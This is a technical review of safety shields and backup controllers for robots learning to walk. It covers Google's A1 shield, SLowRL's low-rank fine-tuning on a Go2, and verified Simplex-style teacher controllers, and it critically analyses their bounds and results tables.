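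The pendulum model does not include rotation or slipping feet, so the group then adjusted the limits through tests on the real A1. They let a random policy drive the robot and looked for limits at which the backup policy could keep it from falling. The published fall counts are from the learning runs that followed.

### The switching rule

The backup policy takes over whenever the robot enters the trigger set $\mathcal{C}_{\text{tri}}$, and keeps control until the hand-back test passes. For that test, let $\hat{T}$ be the simplified model of the robot's motion. Starting from $\hat{s}_t=s_t$, the shield calculates

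$$\hat{s}_{k+1}=\hat{T}\big(\hat{s}_k,\pi_{\text{learner}}(\hat{s}_k)\big)$$

for $w$ steps. The learner regains control only if

$$\hat{s}_{t+k}\notin\mathcal{C}_{\text{tri}}\quad\text{for all } 0\le k\le w.$$

The model, which the MPC already uses, treats the robot as a rigid body with massless legs. It tracks 12 numbers, which give the body's position and orientation and their rates of change. Each prediction step covers 0.016 seconds, so the default of $w=10$ steps covers 0.16 seconds.

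The look-ahead affects only how long an intervention lasts. An intervention begins when the robot's current state crosses a limit, so the learner can explore up to that limit. With $w=0$, the test for ending an intervention covers only the current state, so the learner regains control as soon as the robot is back within its limits.

Yang and colleagues also considered a test that would search for the shortest intervention after which the learner could stay out of the trigger set, but they judged it too slow to run while the robot moves.

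In simulation, the backup policy was another gait network above the same controller. It was trained under random pushes to bring the robot to a standstill at a height of 0.45 metres, and its weights stayed fixed while the learner trained. The learner lost one point of reward for every time step under the backup policy.

### What the performance bound covers

The predictions are only as good as the model, and Yang and colleagues offer a theorem about the cost of its errors. They assume that the robot's true motion is linear, $s'=As+Ba$, and that the shield's model has the same form with slightly wrong matrices $\hat{A}$ and $\hat{B}$. The robot tries to follow a safe target path for $W$ steps, and the cost is its total distance from that path. The theorem states

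$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(\hat{T})]\le\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(T)]+2^{\frac{\alpha}{2}+1}GW\,|\sigma_1(A-\hat{A})|^{\alpha}\left(\frac{2}{\alpha+2}\,|\sigma_1(B-\hat{B})|^{\alpha}a_{\max}^{\alpha}+\|s_1\|_2^{\alpha}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is a matrix's largest singular value, which measures the size of the error. $G$ and $\alpha$ describe how sharply the next state can change, $a_{\max}$ is the size of the largest action and $s_1$ is the starting state. Under this bound, planning with a wrong model adds tracking error that grows at most in proportion to the number of steps.

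The theorem bounds tracking error, but not the number of falls or the chance that the backup policy fails. In the Google blog post *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, Yang (2022) says the aim is a robot that never falls, whatever the learner does, and the theorem cannot establish this. Yang also acknowledges that the analysis leaves out non-linear dynamics and uncertainty about the environment. These omissions are serious for a walking robot, whose dynamics change abruptly whenever a foot lands or slips.

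The inequality as printed also has a problem, because the error in $A$ multiplies the whole extra term. The term therefore vanishes when $\hat{A}$ is correct, however wrong $\hat{B}$ is. But $B$ describes how actions move the robot. If $\hat{A}$ were correct and $\hat{B}$ had the wrong sign, the planner would push the robot away from its target, and the bound would still imply no loss.

### Longer look-ahead or stricter limits

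Yang and colleagues compared their method in simulation with four others. Two were versions of TRPO, an older relative of PPO that also restricts the size of each update. One ignored safety, and the other subtracted a penalty for falling. The third, PCPO, corrects each update to satisfy a limit on expected failures. The fourth, Recovery RL, uses a learned safety critic. All of them used the same arrangement of a gait policy above an MPC. Across four tasks, the new shield reduced falls by 48.6% on average, with similar or better rewards.

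The default shield still failed to prevent a fall in 2.46% of the 13,600 training runs on the catwalk and 7.19% on two-leg balance. A fourth task, pacing, was never tried on hardware and had the highest failure rate, 9.50%. In pacing, both legs on the same side move together. The backup policy used a different gait, so each takeover forced an abrupt change of rhythm and made the robot wobble, which could add to the instability the shield was meant to correct.

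The group then varied the look-ahead and the limits separately on the catwalk. The stricter settings lowered the maximum sideways speed and roll rate from 0.5 to 0.375 and then to 0.25, but left the height and tilt limits unchanged.

| Setting | Falls | Steps under the backup policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w=0$ | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| $w=5$ | 548 | 104,532 | 1,677 |
| $w=10$, default limits | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
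| $w=15$ | 299 | 157,285 | 1,506 |
| $w=20$ | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| $w=10$, stricter limits | 313 | 141,488 | 1,525 |
| $w=10$, strictest limits | 275 | 246,651 | 677 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

Looking five steps ahead made almost no difference, since five steps cover only 0.08 seconds, which is too short to reveal much. Going from no look-ahead to 20 steps cut falls by 63% and increased use of the backup policy by 83%. Reward dropped by about 6%, well within the variation between runs.

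Tightening the limits was much less efficient than lengthening the look-ahead. The strictest limits more than doubled the use of the backup policy and cut reward by 57%, but reduced falls by only 18%. They needed about 2,200 extra backup steps for each fall prevented, compared with about 250 for the longer look-ahead. This is probably because a robot walking with its feet close together naturally sways, so tight limits on sideways motion interrupt ordinary steps. A longer look-ahead only extends interventions that have already started, when a fall is more likely.

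The effect of the strictest limits on falls is also uncertain. The count of 275 falls under those limits has a standard deviation of 137. For the default setting, the paper gives a standard deviation of 34 in one table and 234 in another for the same result. The reduction from 335 falls to 275 could easily be chance, but the loss of reward is much larger than the variation between runs.

### Three tasks on the A1

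On the real robot, the learner improved at all three tasks. It found a gait with slower steps that used 34% less energy than the standard trot. In the catwalk, the robot brought its left and right feet to within 9 centimetres of each other, 40.9% closer than normal. In two-leg balance, it stood on its front right and rear left feet and stayed up by hopping.

| Task | Policy at the start | Data collection | Total hardware time | Falls | Share of steps under the backup policy |
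|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient gait | Untrained | 45 min | 94 min | 0 | 20%, falling to nearly 0 |
| Catwalk | Untrained | 29 min | 87 min | 0 | 6.8% before the first update |
| Two-leg balance | Trained in simulation | 28 min | 115 min | 4 | 82.5%, falling to 67.5% |

The abstract reports fewer than five falls in 115 minutes of hardware time. That time matches the hardest task, two-leg balance, although the abstract sounds as if it gives a total for all the experiments. The project page by Yang and colleagues lists 115 minutes for two-leg balance and 296 for all three tasks, including the robot's automatic walks back to its starting position. Data collection alone took 102 minutes across the three tasks. In two-leg balance, the robot spent three quarters of its time walking back, and it fell about once every seven minutes during the 28 minutes of actual training.

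The shield worked least well on two-leg balance, the case that matters most for policies trained in simulation. The pretrained policy jumped poorly on the real robot and kept setting off the shield. The backup policy controlled 82.5% of steps at first and 67.5% at the end. If that share fell steadily, the learner was in control for only about seven of the 28 minutes. Its best result still improved to four jumps, from two according to the paper or one according to the project page and Yang's blog post.

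The walking tasks are better evidence that a shield can almost stop intervening as the learner improves. Simulated catwalk training still produced hundreds of falls, but over 13,600 attempts, far more than a robot can make in 29 minutes. The lack of falls on hardware therefore does not show that the shield was more reliable there than in simulation.

The published figures for Recovery RL on the A1 cover only the first 4,000 steps of the catwalk. During those steps, its pessimistic critic put the backup policy in control 75.6% of the time, compared with 6.8% for the fixed limits. Yang and colleagues took this as a sign that Recovery RL would need far more steps to learn, and left it out of their full hardware experiments.

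### A simpler shield on the real robot

The shield that protected the A1 differed from the one in the simulated experiments in three ways.

First, it had no look-ahead, because the onboard computer could not run the predictions fast enough. The group instead set $w=0$ and had each takeover last one second. Like the look-ahead, this fixed delay stops control from switching rapidly back and forth, but it does not depend on what the learner will do next, so a takeover may end too early or too late. The hardware results therefore do not test the prediction step, which was the method's main new idea and the subject of its theorem. In simulation, switching off the look-ahead without adding a fixed delay led to 64% more falls than the default.

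The group also changed the backup policy from a neural network trained in simulation to an MPC with settings tuned in simulation, which worked better on the real robot. They suggest that the MPC has fewer adjustable parameters, so less can go wrong in the transfer. This qualifies the assumption in *Protective Policy Transfer* that a policy trained for safety transfers better than one trained for a task. Even if it does, it may still transfer worse than a conventional controller.

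The third difference was that the researchers adjusted the limits on the physical robot. A video on the project page shows that with looser limits in two-leg balance, the backup policy took over too late to spread the feet 63% wider than usual, which is how it normally steadies the robot. The right limits therefore depend on how quickly a particular backup policy can act, so capturability theory alone is not enough to set them.

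A shield with a weak recovery policy can be worse than no shield. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) found that weak recovery policies on a simulated two-legged walker led to about three times as many falls as ordinary PPO. They recommend measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before relying on it in training.

Later work used such measurements to set the trigger automatically. In *SAC-Loco*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) collected simulated states from the moments before a quadruped fell, started their recovery policy from each one and recorded whether the robot recovered. They then trained a network to predict the outcome, and the recovery policy took over when the predicted chance of success fell below 0.9. This comes close to learning the trigger set as Yang and colleagues define it, since the network predicts whether this particular recovery policy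 can still save the robot from its current state.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the network with a fixed limit of 1 radian per second on how fast the body tips, failures in simulation increased. That limit is a much cruder rule than the Google group's combination of height, tilt and speed, so the result does not show that a learned trigger would have outperformed theirs. Zhang and colleagues' network also worked on a real Unitree Go2, which stayed up while a person pulled it with a rope to try to make it fall. However, both of the policies it switched between were fixed, so it was not tested with a policy that was still learning.

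## A jumping quadruped: small policy updates with a recovery policy

A shield acts when the robot is close to falling, but it does not stop fine-tuning from making the policy worse. SLowRL (Daneshmand et al., March 2026) therefore also restricts the updates. It freezes the weights learned in simulation and trains only a small correction to them, while a recovery policy guards against falls. The robot was a Unitree Go2, a later model from the maker of Google's A1, and the tasks were trotting and jumping.

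### A fragile policy with a cautious backup

SLowRL starts from the kind of policy that Omar and Khadiv (2025) developed in *Learning to Act Through Contact*. The policy receives a contact plan that specifies where each foot should touch the ground, for how long, and when it should be in the air. A trot and a jump are just different plans. The policy earns reward when the robot's feet follow the plan and loses reward for things like high joint speeds, large torques and jerky actions. The total is negative when the penalties outweigh the rewards, as they did in SLowRL's hardware tests.

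Omar and Khadiv trained their policy with heavily randomised physics, and it worked on a real quadruped without fine-tuning. Daneshmand and colleagues deliberately started from a more fragile policy, in keeping with their view that heavy randomisation makes a robot too cautious. Heavier randomisation might therefore have closed part of the gap that SLowRL closes. The hardware comparison did not include a heavily randomised policy, so it does not show which approach produces the better jump.

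The shield hands control to the recovery policy when the robot's pitch or roll leaves a range that the researchers chose by hand. Tilt is a useful warning sign because a jump changes the body's height on purpose but should keep it roughly level. The recovery policy did train with randomised physics, which can make a policy cautious, but caution is less of a drawback when the policy only has to steady the robot. It has no task of its own, so the same recovery policy can protect both the trot and the jump.

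### Freezing the weights and learning a correction

The restricted update is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed it to make fine-tuning large language models cheaper. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, $W_0$. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of that matrix. LoRA leaves $W_0$ as it is and learns two thin matrices, whose product it adds:

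$$W=W_0+BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times k}.$$

The number $r$ limits the rank of the correction, which is the number of independent rows it contains. With $r=1$, for example,

$$BA=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\4&0&2\\-2&0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every row is a multiple of $(2,0,1)$. For an input $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$, the matrix $A$ computes a single number, $2x_1+x_3$, and $B$ adds it to the three outputs in the fixed proportions $1:2:-1$. The correction therefore does not depend on $x_2$, and it always changes the second output by twice as much as the first. A rank-2 correction would add another input pattern with its own set of proportions.

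In this small example, LoRA trains six numbers instead of nine. In a layer with 400 inputs and 400 outputs, a rank-1 correction has 800 trainable numbers, compared with 160,000 for full fine-tuning.

Hu and colleagues fill $A$ with random numbers and $B$ with zeros. The product $BA$ is then zero, so the policy initially behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning. If both matrices were random, the correction would disturb the robot's gait before it had learned anything. But they cannot both be zero. If $G$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to $W$, the gradients for the two matrices are

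$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B}=GA^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A}=B^{\top}G.$$

Only $B$ starts at zero, because if both matrices did, both gradients would be zero and training would never start. The first update changes $B$, and $A$ can change from the next update onward.

A low rank limits the directions in which a layer can change, but not how far it can change in them. A rank-1 correction with large entries could still ruin a gait, so LoRA does not guarantee safety. Experiments are needed to test whether it makes fine-tuning safer. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) had already compared full and low-rank updates for a flying robot facing unknown disturbances.

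### Separating the shield from the restricted update

Daneshmand and colleagues report average failures over four training runs with different random seeds. The last row below adds a comparison they did not make.

| Method | Failures in trot | Failures in jump |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no shield | 14.25 | 69 |
| Full fine-tuning, shield | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Low-rank update, shield | 0 | 2 |
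| Low-rank update, no shield | not reported | not reported |

These counts almost certainly come from a simulator. The group also took a policy trained in one simulator, IsaacLab, and fine-tuned it in another, MuJoCo, as a stand-in for the move to a real robot. The table covers both tasks with and without a shield, but the hardware results cover only the jump and include no unshielded learner. An average of 69 failures over four runs also means 276 failures in total, which would be a lot for a real Go2.

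With full fine-tuning, the shield cut failures by 47% in the trot and 75% in the jump. With the shield still on, switching to low-rank updates eliminated the remaining trot failures and 89% of the remaining jump failures. Both parts of SLowRL therefore seem to help, and the low-rank updates clearly reduce failures beyond what the shield achieves alone.

The table doesn't show how much the shield adds once the updates are low-rank. If the effects of the shield and the low-rank updates multiplied, a low-rank learner without a shield would average about 8 jump failures ($69\times 2/17.5$), and the shield would prevent about 6 of them. For the trot, the same calculation gives zero failures even without a shield. But the effects may not multiply, for instance because a policy that has changed little may reach unsafe states that are easier to recover from. Testing low-rank updates without a shield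 would have settled the question, and in a simulator the extra falls would have done no damage.

The paper's text is also inconsistent with its table. The text gives 27 failures for shielded full fine-tuning on the jump, but the table gives 17.5. With 27, the shield would reduce failures by 61%, not 75%. The discussion reports a zero-failure rate for SLowRL, but the table shows an average of 2 failures on the jump, so the abstract's "near-zero" is more accurate.

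The way PPO handled the recovery policy's actions may also have affected the shielded results. Daneshmand and colleagues later argued in *SafeExplorer* that PPO's updates become biased when recovery actions are treated as the learner's own. SLowRL does not explain how it handled those actions, so shielded full fine-tuning might have done better if they had been handled differently.

### Where the 46.5% time saving comes from

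The paper's headline figure is a 46.5% reduction in fine-tuning time, the mean of 38% for the trot and 55% for the jump, both measured in MuJoCo. Fine-tuning time is how long the policy took to regain the reward it had earned in IsaacLab. One sentence in the paper has the time falling "to" 38% and 55%, which would mean reductions of 62% and 45%, but the figure captions and the headline average both indicate reductions *by* 38% and 55%.

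Most of the 38% saving probably came from the low-rank update and its training settings, because the shield seems to have barely changed how fast full fine-tuning learned to trot. Daneshmand and colleagues report that full fine-tuning learned in nearly the same way with and without the shield, because there were fewer than 20 failures. In the table, that description fits the trot. They attribute the saving to safety, arguing that a robot that falls less often loses less time to restarts and mechanical downtime, but a simulated robot has no mechanical downtime.

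The group used elapsed time as a proxy for how much experience the robot needs. In a simulator, elapsed time also includes the time spent computing each update, so a 46.5% reduction may not mean 46.5% less practice on a real robot.

### Whether rank 1 is enough

Daneshmand and colleagues tried ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8 with all other settings fixed. Rank 1 regained the pretrained policy's reward after 75 minutes, while the higher ranks learned more slowly and in some cases did not reach that reward in time. The 75-minute limit favours rank 1 because they chose it to match the time rank 1 needed, so they also ran every rank for 230 minutes. The lower ranks still earned the highest average rewards. They suggest that the extra directions at higher ranks make learning noisier, because each foot contact suddenly changes the forces on the robot.

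In *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyngset, Raanaas and colleagues (2026) got a different result with a simulated robot arm. They trained a policy with PPO to pick up and place a cylinder, then fine-tuned it for six other tasks, training each variant 100 times per task. Rank 1 consistently succeeded on four tasks, such as opening a drawer or a window, but usually took slightly longer than higher ranks. The two harder tasks, basketball and unplugging a peg, needed a rank of about 2 to 8.

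The two results are compatible if learning a new task takes a more complex correction than adapting a known task to slightly different physics. Daneshmand and colleagues tested only flat ground and moderate disturbances, so they expect that stairs or debris might need a higher rank.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, may also explain part of the difference. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports language-model experiments in which reinforcement learning progressed almost identically at every rank and with full fine-tuning when the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. They also multiplied $BA$ by $\alpha/r$, where $\alpha$ is a constant, as Hu and colleagues did. This factor makes early learning nearly independent of rank.

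Lyngset and colleagues' formula has no such factor, so a higher rank may have given them larger effective steps. They used a learning rate of 0.0001 throughout, which is low enough that larger steps could speed up learning. SLowRL used a rate a hundred times as high, 0.01, for its low-rank updates, and larger steps could do harm there. If SLowRL also left out the factor, the advantage it reports for rank 1 may be partly due to step size.

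The learning rate also matters for the comparison with full fine-tuning, for which SLowRL used 0.001. Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate that suits full fine-tuning, so the ratio between SLowRL's two rates is reasonable. But 0.001 may still not be the best rate for full fine-tuning on this robot. A lower rate might have caused fewer falls, though it might also have slowed learning.

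Daneshmand and colleagues cite the Thinking Machines article to support very low ranks, but its theoretical argument does not easily apply to robots. Thinking Machines estimated that each attempt at a maths problem, marked only right or wrong, provides about one bit of information. A training run of 320,000 attempts therefore provides about 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 correction to their language model has 3 million trainable numbers to store them. A robot receives a graded reward at every time step, so an attempt can provide far more than one bit. Its networks are also much smaller. In Lyngset and colleagues' policies, for example, a rank-1 correction had only 4,082 trainable numbers. The rank tests on the quadruped are therefore better evidence for rank 1 than the argument about bits.

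Those tests applied the correction to every layer of the network. Correcting only the output layer, or only the input and output layers, did worse, as did using a separate small network to adjust the policy's actions directly. Daneshmand and colleagues concluded that the correction needs to change how the policy processes its sensor readings as well as the actions it chooses.

### Why the critic has to adapt too

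In its simplest form, PPO's comparison of an action's outcome with the critic's prediction is

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

where $V(s)$ is the return that the critic predicts from state $s$. A positive $\delta_t$ makes the action more likely.

Some of the errors that $V$ learned in simulation do little harm. If the critic overestimates every state by 3 and $\gamma=0.99$, the errors nearly cancel and $\delta_t$ changes by only $-0.03$. But if it overestimates only one kind of landing by 3, because that landing was easier on the simulated ground, $\delta_t$ is 2.97 too high for actions that lead to it, and PPO makes those actions more likely.

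Daneshmand and colleagues compared low-rank corrections to both the actor and the critic with corrections to the actor alone. With the critic frozen, the robot did not learn a good gait. The critic's final loss, a measure of its prediction error, was 0.2 when the critic was frozen and 0.007 when it could adapt. This is a factor of about 29, although the paper calls it two orders of magnitude. If the loss is a mean squared error, as is usual, the typical error was about five times as large with the critic frozen.

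A critic trained on new data will almost always fit that data better than a frozen one, so the difference in loss is unsurprising. The failure to learn a good gait is stronger evidence that the old critic was harming the actor's updates. The experiment did not pair a low-rank actor with a fully trainable critic, so it does not show that the critic's correction should also be low-rank.

### An hour on the real Go2

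In jump training on the real robot, SLowRL raised the average reward from −19 to −7 in 60 minutes, while shielded full fine-tuning levelled off near −15. SLowRL also made the robot's pattern of foot contacts 9% more consistent.

Both learners had the shield, so this experiment can't show how much the shield helped. It tests the restricted update, although the learners again differed in learning rate too. The hardware section doesn't report falls or how often the recovery policy took over, so SLowRL's large reduction in failures is shown only in simulation.

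According to the abstract, a rank-1 correction is enough to recover the pretrained policy's performance in the real world. However, the rank comparison that shows this recovery was run in MuJoCo simulation. For the physical robot, the paper reports a clear improvement in reward but doesn't give the simulated reward needed to judge whether the recovery was complete.

### Why people still choose the safe region

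Daneshmand and colleagues consider their hand-designed safe region a significant limitation of SLowRL. They report, without figures, that regions learned purely in simulation were often ineffective. This is consistent with Google's experience with a safety critic that was pretrained in simulation and was overcautious.

A safe region is harder to correct on hardware than an ordinary critic, because the critic can learn from the reward at every step, while correcting the safe region depends on real failures. These are scarce, and a good shield makes them scarcer. Li and colleagues froze their shield because real failures are so scarce.

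Interventions could provide some of the missing data, because each one shows whether the recovery policy could save the robot from a particular state. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of data to train their trigger in simulation. But interventions begin at the current boundary, so they provide little data on states well beyond it.

Limits on pitch and roll avoid part of the problem, because the robot can measure its tilt directly and a given angle means the same thing in a simulator and on a real floor. But the largest tilt the robot can recover from may differ between the two, since it depends on friction, motor strength and how fast the body is turning.

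The group's later work still relies on human judgement. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand and colleagues define the safe region by how far the body's height and tilt are from a normal standing pose. The region starts small and grows during training, but the researchers choose its maximum size for each robot. Their simulated tests with regions of constant size showed that this choice affects the results.

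## A quadruped taught by a verified controller

Google's group tuned its takeover limits on the physical robot, and Daneshmand and colleagues chose theirs by hand. In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024) calculated both the takeover region and the backup policy from a physics model. They proved that the backup policy keeps the robot safe if the model's errors stay within a certain bound. They then fine-tuned a simulation-trained policy on a real Unitree A1, the type of robot Google had used.

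### Simple software guarding complex software

The design applies the Simplex architecture, an older idea from software engineering that Lui Sha, one of the co-authors, described in 2001. The architecture has two components, one that performs well but is too complex to verify and a simple one that engineers can verify. The complex component runs until it threatens to break a safety requirement, and then the simple one takes over. Crenshaw's doctoral thesis (2008) describes this as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

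Sorting a list is an easy case. A fast new sorting program may contain bugs, but the final list will still be correct if a short checker tests the output and a slow, verified program redoes the job whenever the output is wrong. A robot cannot undo a fall, so its simple controller has to take over while it can still prevent one.

Cao and colleagues call the learner the student and the backup policy the teacher. The student adds the output of a neural network to that of a fixed linear controller:

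$$a_{\text{student}}=a_{\text{net}}+Fs.$$

Here $s$ lists the robot's deviations from its targets for height, speed, orientation and rotation. The actions are body accelerations, which lower-level software converts into motor torques. The network trains with DDPG, which is off-policy like SAC but has a deterministic actor.

### The safety envelope

The teacher's trigger depends on a single number, $V(s)=s^{\top}Ps$, where $P$ is a matrix that the group computes from the safety limits and a linear model of the robot. The safety envelope is the set of states with

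$$s^{\top}Ps\le 1.$$

This set is an ellipsoid around the target that lies entirely within the safety limits. The teacher takes over when $V$ reaches a threshold $\varepsilon$ below 1. The main text gives $\varepsilon=0.65$ for the A1, but the appendix gives 0.6.

A two-dimensional example shows how this works. In the A1 test, the body's height could deviate by up to 0.12 metres from its target and its forward speed by up to 0.35 metres per second. For these two quantities alone, one ellipse that fits the limits comes from

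$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1/0.12^2&0\\0&1/0.35^2\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}69.4&0\\0&8.16\end{pmatrix},\qquad V=\left(\frac{\Delta h}{0.12}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta v}{0.35}\right)^2.$$

| Height deviation | Speed deviation | $V$ | Result at $\varepsilon=0.65$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03 m | +0.10 m/s | 0.14 | The student keeps control |
| −0.06 m | +0.224 m/s | 0.66 | The teacher takes over |
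| −0.10 m | +0.30 m/s | 1.43 | Outside the envelope |

The last state is within both limits, but the envelope excludes it because both deviations are large at once. This ellipse covers 79% of the permitted rectangle. With four limits, as in the A1 test, an ellipsoid of this kind would cover only 31% of the permitted box, so the envelope can exclude many states that are within the limits.

The actual $P$ can also have off-diagonal entries, which tilt the ellipsoid. They can reflect, for example, that a low body is in less danger if it is already rising.

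### Computing the teacher's controller while the robot walks

Suppose the teacher takes over at state $s_t$. It steers towards the point $s^*=\chi s_t$, with $\chi=0.25$, which is three quarters of the way back to the target. In the table's second row, that point is 1.5 centimetres below the target height and 0.056 metres per second too fast. With $e=s-s^*$ as the remaining distance, the teacher's action is $\hat F e$, and the robot moves according to

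$$e_{k+1}=Ae_k+B\hat Fe_k+h(e_k).$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ come from a model of the robot as a single rigid body, updated with its current orientation. The term $h$ is the model's error.

The teacher needs a gain $\hat F$, and a matrix $\hat P$ to measure distance, such that the squared distance shrinks by a factor $\beta<1$ at every step:

$$e_{k+1}^{\top}\hat Pe_{k+1}\le\beta\,e_k^{\top}\hat Pe_k.$$

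Searching for both matrices directly is awkward because the condition multiplies them together. Substituting $Q=\hat P^{-1}$ and $R=\hat FQ$ turns it into a linear matrix inequality, in which the unknowns appear only linearly:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\left(\beta-\kappa\eta\left(1+\tfrac1\omega\right)\right)Q&(AQ+BR)^{\top}\\AQ+BR&\tfrac{1}{1+\omega}Q\end{pmatrix}\succ0.$$

The symbol $\succ0$ means that the matrix $M$ on the left is positive definite, so $x^{\top}Mx>0$ for every non-zero vector $x$. Cao and colleagues report that standard solvers take 0.01 to 0.04 seconds on such problems. The solver runs continuously in parallel with the student, so a recent gain is ready when the teacher takes over.

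The constant $\kappa$ limits the model error, $\eta$ limits how far $\hat P$ may differ from $P$, and $\omega$ is a tuning constant. A larger $\kappa$ makes the inequality harder to satisfy. The settings for the A1 were $\kappa=0.02$, $\eta=1.1$ and a shrink factor of 0.99. The appendix prints the shrink factor as $\alpha$, but it appears to be $\beta$. Even with the best choice of $\omega$, the modelled distance must then shrink by about 15% per step to guarantee that the real distance shrinks by 0.5%, because $\sqrt{0.99}-\sqrt{0.02\times1.1}\approx0.85$.

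The teacher keeps control for at least $\tau$ steps, to bring the robot well inside the envelope and to collect examples of safe behaviour. The time needed to reduce the squared distance to $\delta$ is

$$\tau\ge\frac{\ln\delta-\ln\left(e_t^{\top}\hat Pe_t\right)}{\ln\beta}.$$

The group used $\tau=10$. At $\beta=0.99$, ten steps guarantee only a 10% reduction in the squared distance, and halving it would take 69 steps. If the teacher takes over at $V=0.65$, the proof guarantees only that $V$ is below about 0.647 when the student regains control. The real teacher may recover much faster, but the theorem does not guarantee that ten steps leave the student much margin before the teacher takes over again.

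The robot must also stay inside the envelope during the recovery. The theorem guarantees this if

$$(1-\chi)^2\eta\varepsilon+\chi^2\varepsilon\le0.5.$$

The left side is 0.44 at $\varepsilon=0.65$ and 0.41 at $\varepsilon=0.6$, so either value works. However, the proof assumes that the teacher takes over no later than $V=\varepsilon$, and a robot that checks its state at intervals may already have passed that threshold. This probably matters little, because by the triangle inequality the same settings keep the robot inside the envelope for any takeover up to $V\approx0.93$. The guarantee would fail in this way only if the student pushed $V$ from below 0.65 to above 0.93 in one step.

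### Putting the teacher's action in the replay buffer

During an intervention, the replay buffer receives the teacher's action in place of the student's, whereas Yang and colleagues kept the learner's proposal and added a penalty. The student's fixed controller cannot learn, so the record attributes the rest of the action to the network:

$$a_{\text{net}}\leftarrow a_{\text{teacher}}-Fs.$$

If the teacher accelerates the robot by 3 metres per second squared and the fixed controller would have contributed 1, the buffer records 2 as the network's action.

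The main part of the reward is $s_k^{\top}Hs_k-V(s_{k+1})$. Its first term is the value of $V$ that the linear model predicts for the next step if the fixed controller acts alone. The network therefore earns reward when the robot ends up closer to its target than the model predicted. A teacher action that brings the robot back from the edge of the envelope tends to earn a high reward, so the critic learns to assign higher values to such actions near the edge.

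### A bound that a foot can break

The guarantee depends on an assumption about how quickly the model error can change from one state to another. For any two points $e_1$ and $e_2$ in the region where the teacher works,

$$\left(h(e_1)-h(e_2)\right)^{\top}P\left(h(e_1)-h(e_2)\right)\le\kappa\,(e_1-e_2)^{\top}P(e_1-e_2).$$

At $\kappa=0.02$, the errors at two states may differ by at most $\sqrt{0.02}\approx0.14$ times the distance between the states. This allows non-linear motion, unlike the theorem behind Google's shield, but rules out sudden changes.

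Walking involves sudden changes in foot contact, so two states can differ by 1 millimetre in body height while a foot grips the floor in one and has just left it in the other. If the teacher commands 3 metres per second squared of forward acceleration, the robot achieves it only when the foot grips. After a thirtieth of a second, the two model errors differ by 0.1 metres per second. Measured with the example $P$, the states are 0.008 apart and the errors are 0.29 apart. The ratio is 34, but the assumption permits at most 0.14.

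The proof also requires the model error to be zero at the point the teacher steers towards, which is not part of the stated assumption. Even a constant sideways push from a slope or a heavy load would violate this requirement.

The teacher is verified only on the assumption that the bound holds. Engineers could test the bound by recording the model's prediction error at each step and comparing pairs of states. One pair that violated the bound would refute it, but no finite set of recordings could confirm it for every state in the region. Pairs of nearly identical states would be hard to judge, because sensor noise could account for most of the difference. Cao and colleagues used $\kappa=0.02$ for both the A1 and a simulated pole balancing on a cart, but report no measurement behind either choice.

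### Five minutes of learning on the A1

The student trained in simulation to walk at 0.6 metres per second, with randomised forces and delays. On the real robot, Cao and colleagues lowered the target speed to 0.35 metres per second. Each episode was a 15-second walk, so 20 episodes gave five minutes of learning. Besides the limits on height and speed, the robot's heading could deviate by at most 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) and change by at most 0.3 radians per second.

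The experiment compared the pretrained policy without further learning, the same policy after 20 episodes of learning without a teacher, and the student with its teacher in the first episode. According to the paper, neither policy without a teacher stayed safe. With the teacher, the robot's height and speed stayed within their limits in all the plotted episodes (1, 5, 10, 15 and 20). The first-episode result mostly reflects the teacher, since the student had hardly begun to learn.

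The group switched off the teacher in the 20th episode to see whether the student had learned to be safe. A video shows the robot walking safely without the teacher. This is encouraging, but a policy that fell in half its episodes would pass a single test like this half the time.

The evidence is plotted trajectories, reward curves and videos, without failure counts over many runs. The trajectory plots cover height and forward speed but not heading. The reward curves rise faster with the teacher, but they include steps that the teacher controlled, so part of the advantage may come from the teacher's own performance.

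The change in speed also makes the comparison harder to interpret. Cao and colleagues attribute the pretrained policy's failure to the sim-to-real gap and unforeseen conditions, but the new target speed could also explain it. A real-world run at the original 0.6 metres per second would have separated the two explanations.

### Rough terrain in simulation

Cai, Mao and colleagues (2025) built the next version for rough ground. In *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments*, they added a depth camera, a map of nearby obstacles and a planner that chooses the robot's speed and turning. They also limited the teacher's accelerations and derived a minimum time for it to bring the robot back. Their shrink factor of 0.8 guarantees that the squared distance falls by 89% in ten steps, a much stronger requirement than in the 2024 design.

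All the tests used a simulated Unitree Go2. It walked from flat ground onto uneven terrain with loose stones, large rocks and trees, following four waypoints. The results after 4,500 training episodes were:

| Controller | Travel time | Energy used |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 59.3 s | 29,271 J |
| Comparable learner without a teacher | 56.6 s | 27,722 J |
| Student with teacher | 45.4 s | 22,278 J |

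None of the three fell or hit an obstacle in these runs. The student with its teacher was 23% faster than the teacher alone and used 24% less energy, so it had learned to do more than copy the teacher. But after 1,500 episodes, the student still hit an obstacle, and the learner without a teacher fell. The teacher's limits covered only speed and height, so the teacher could keep the robot upright but not stop it from walking into a tree.

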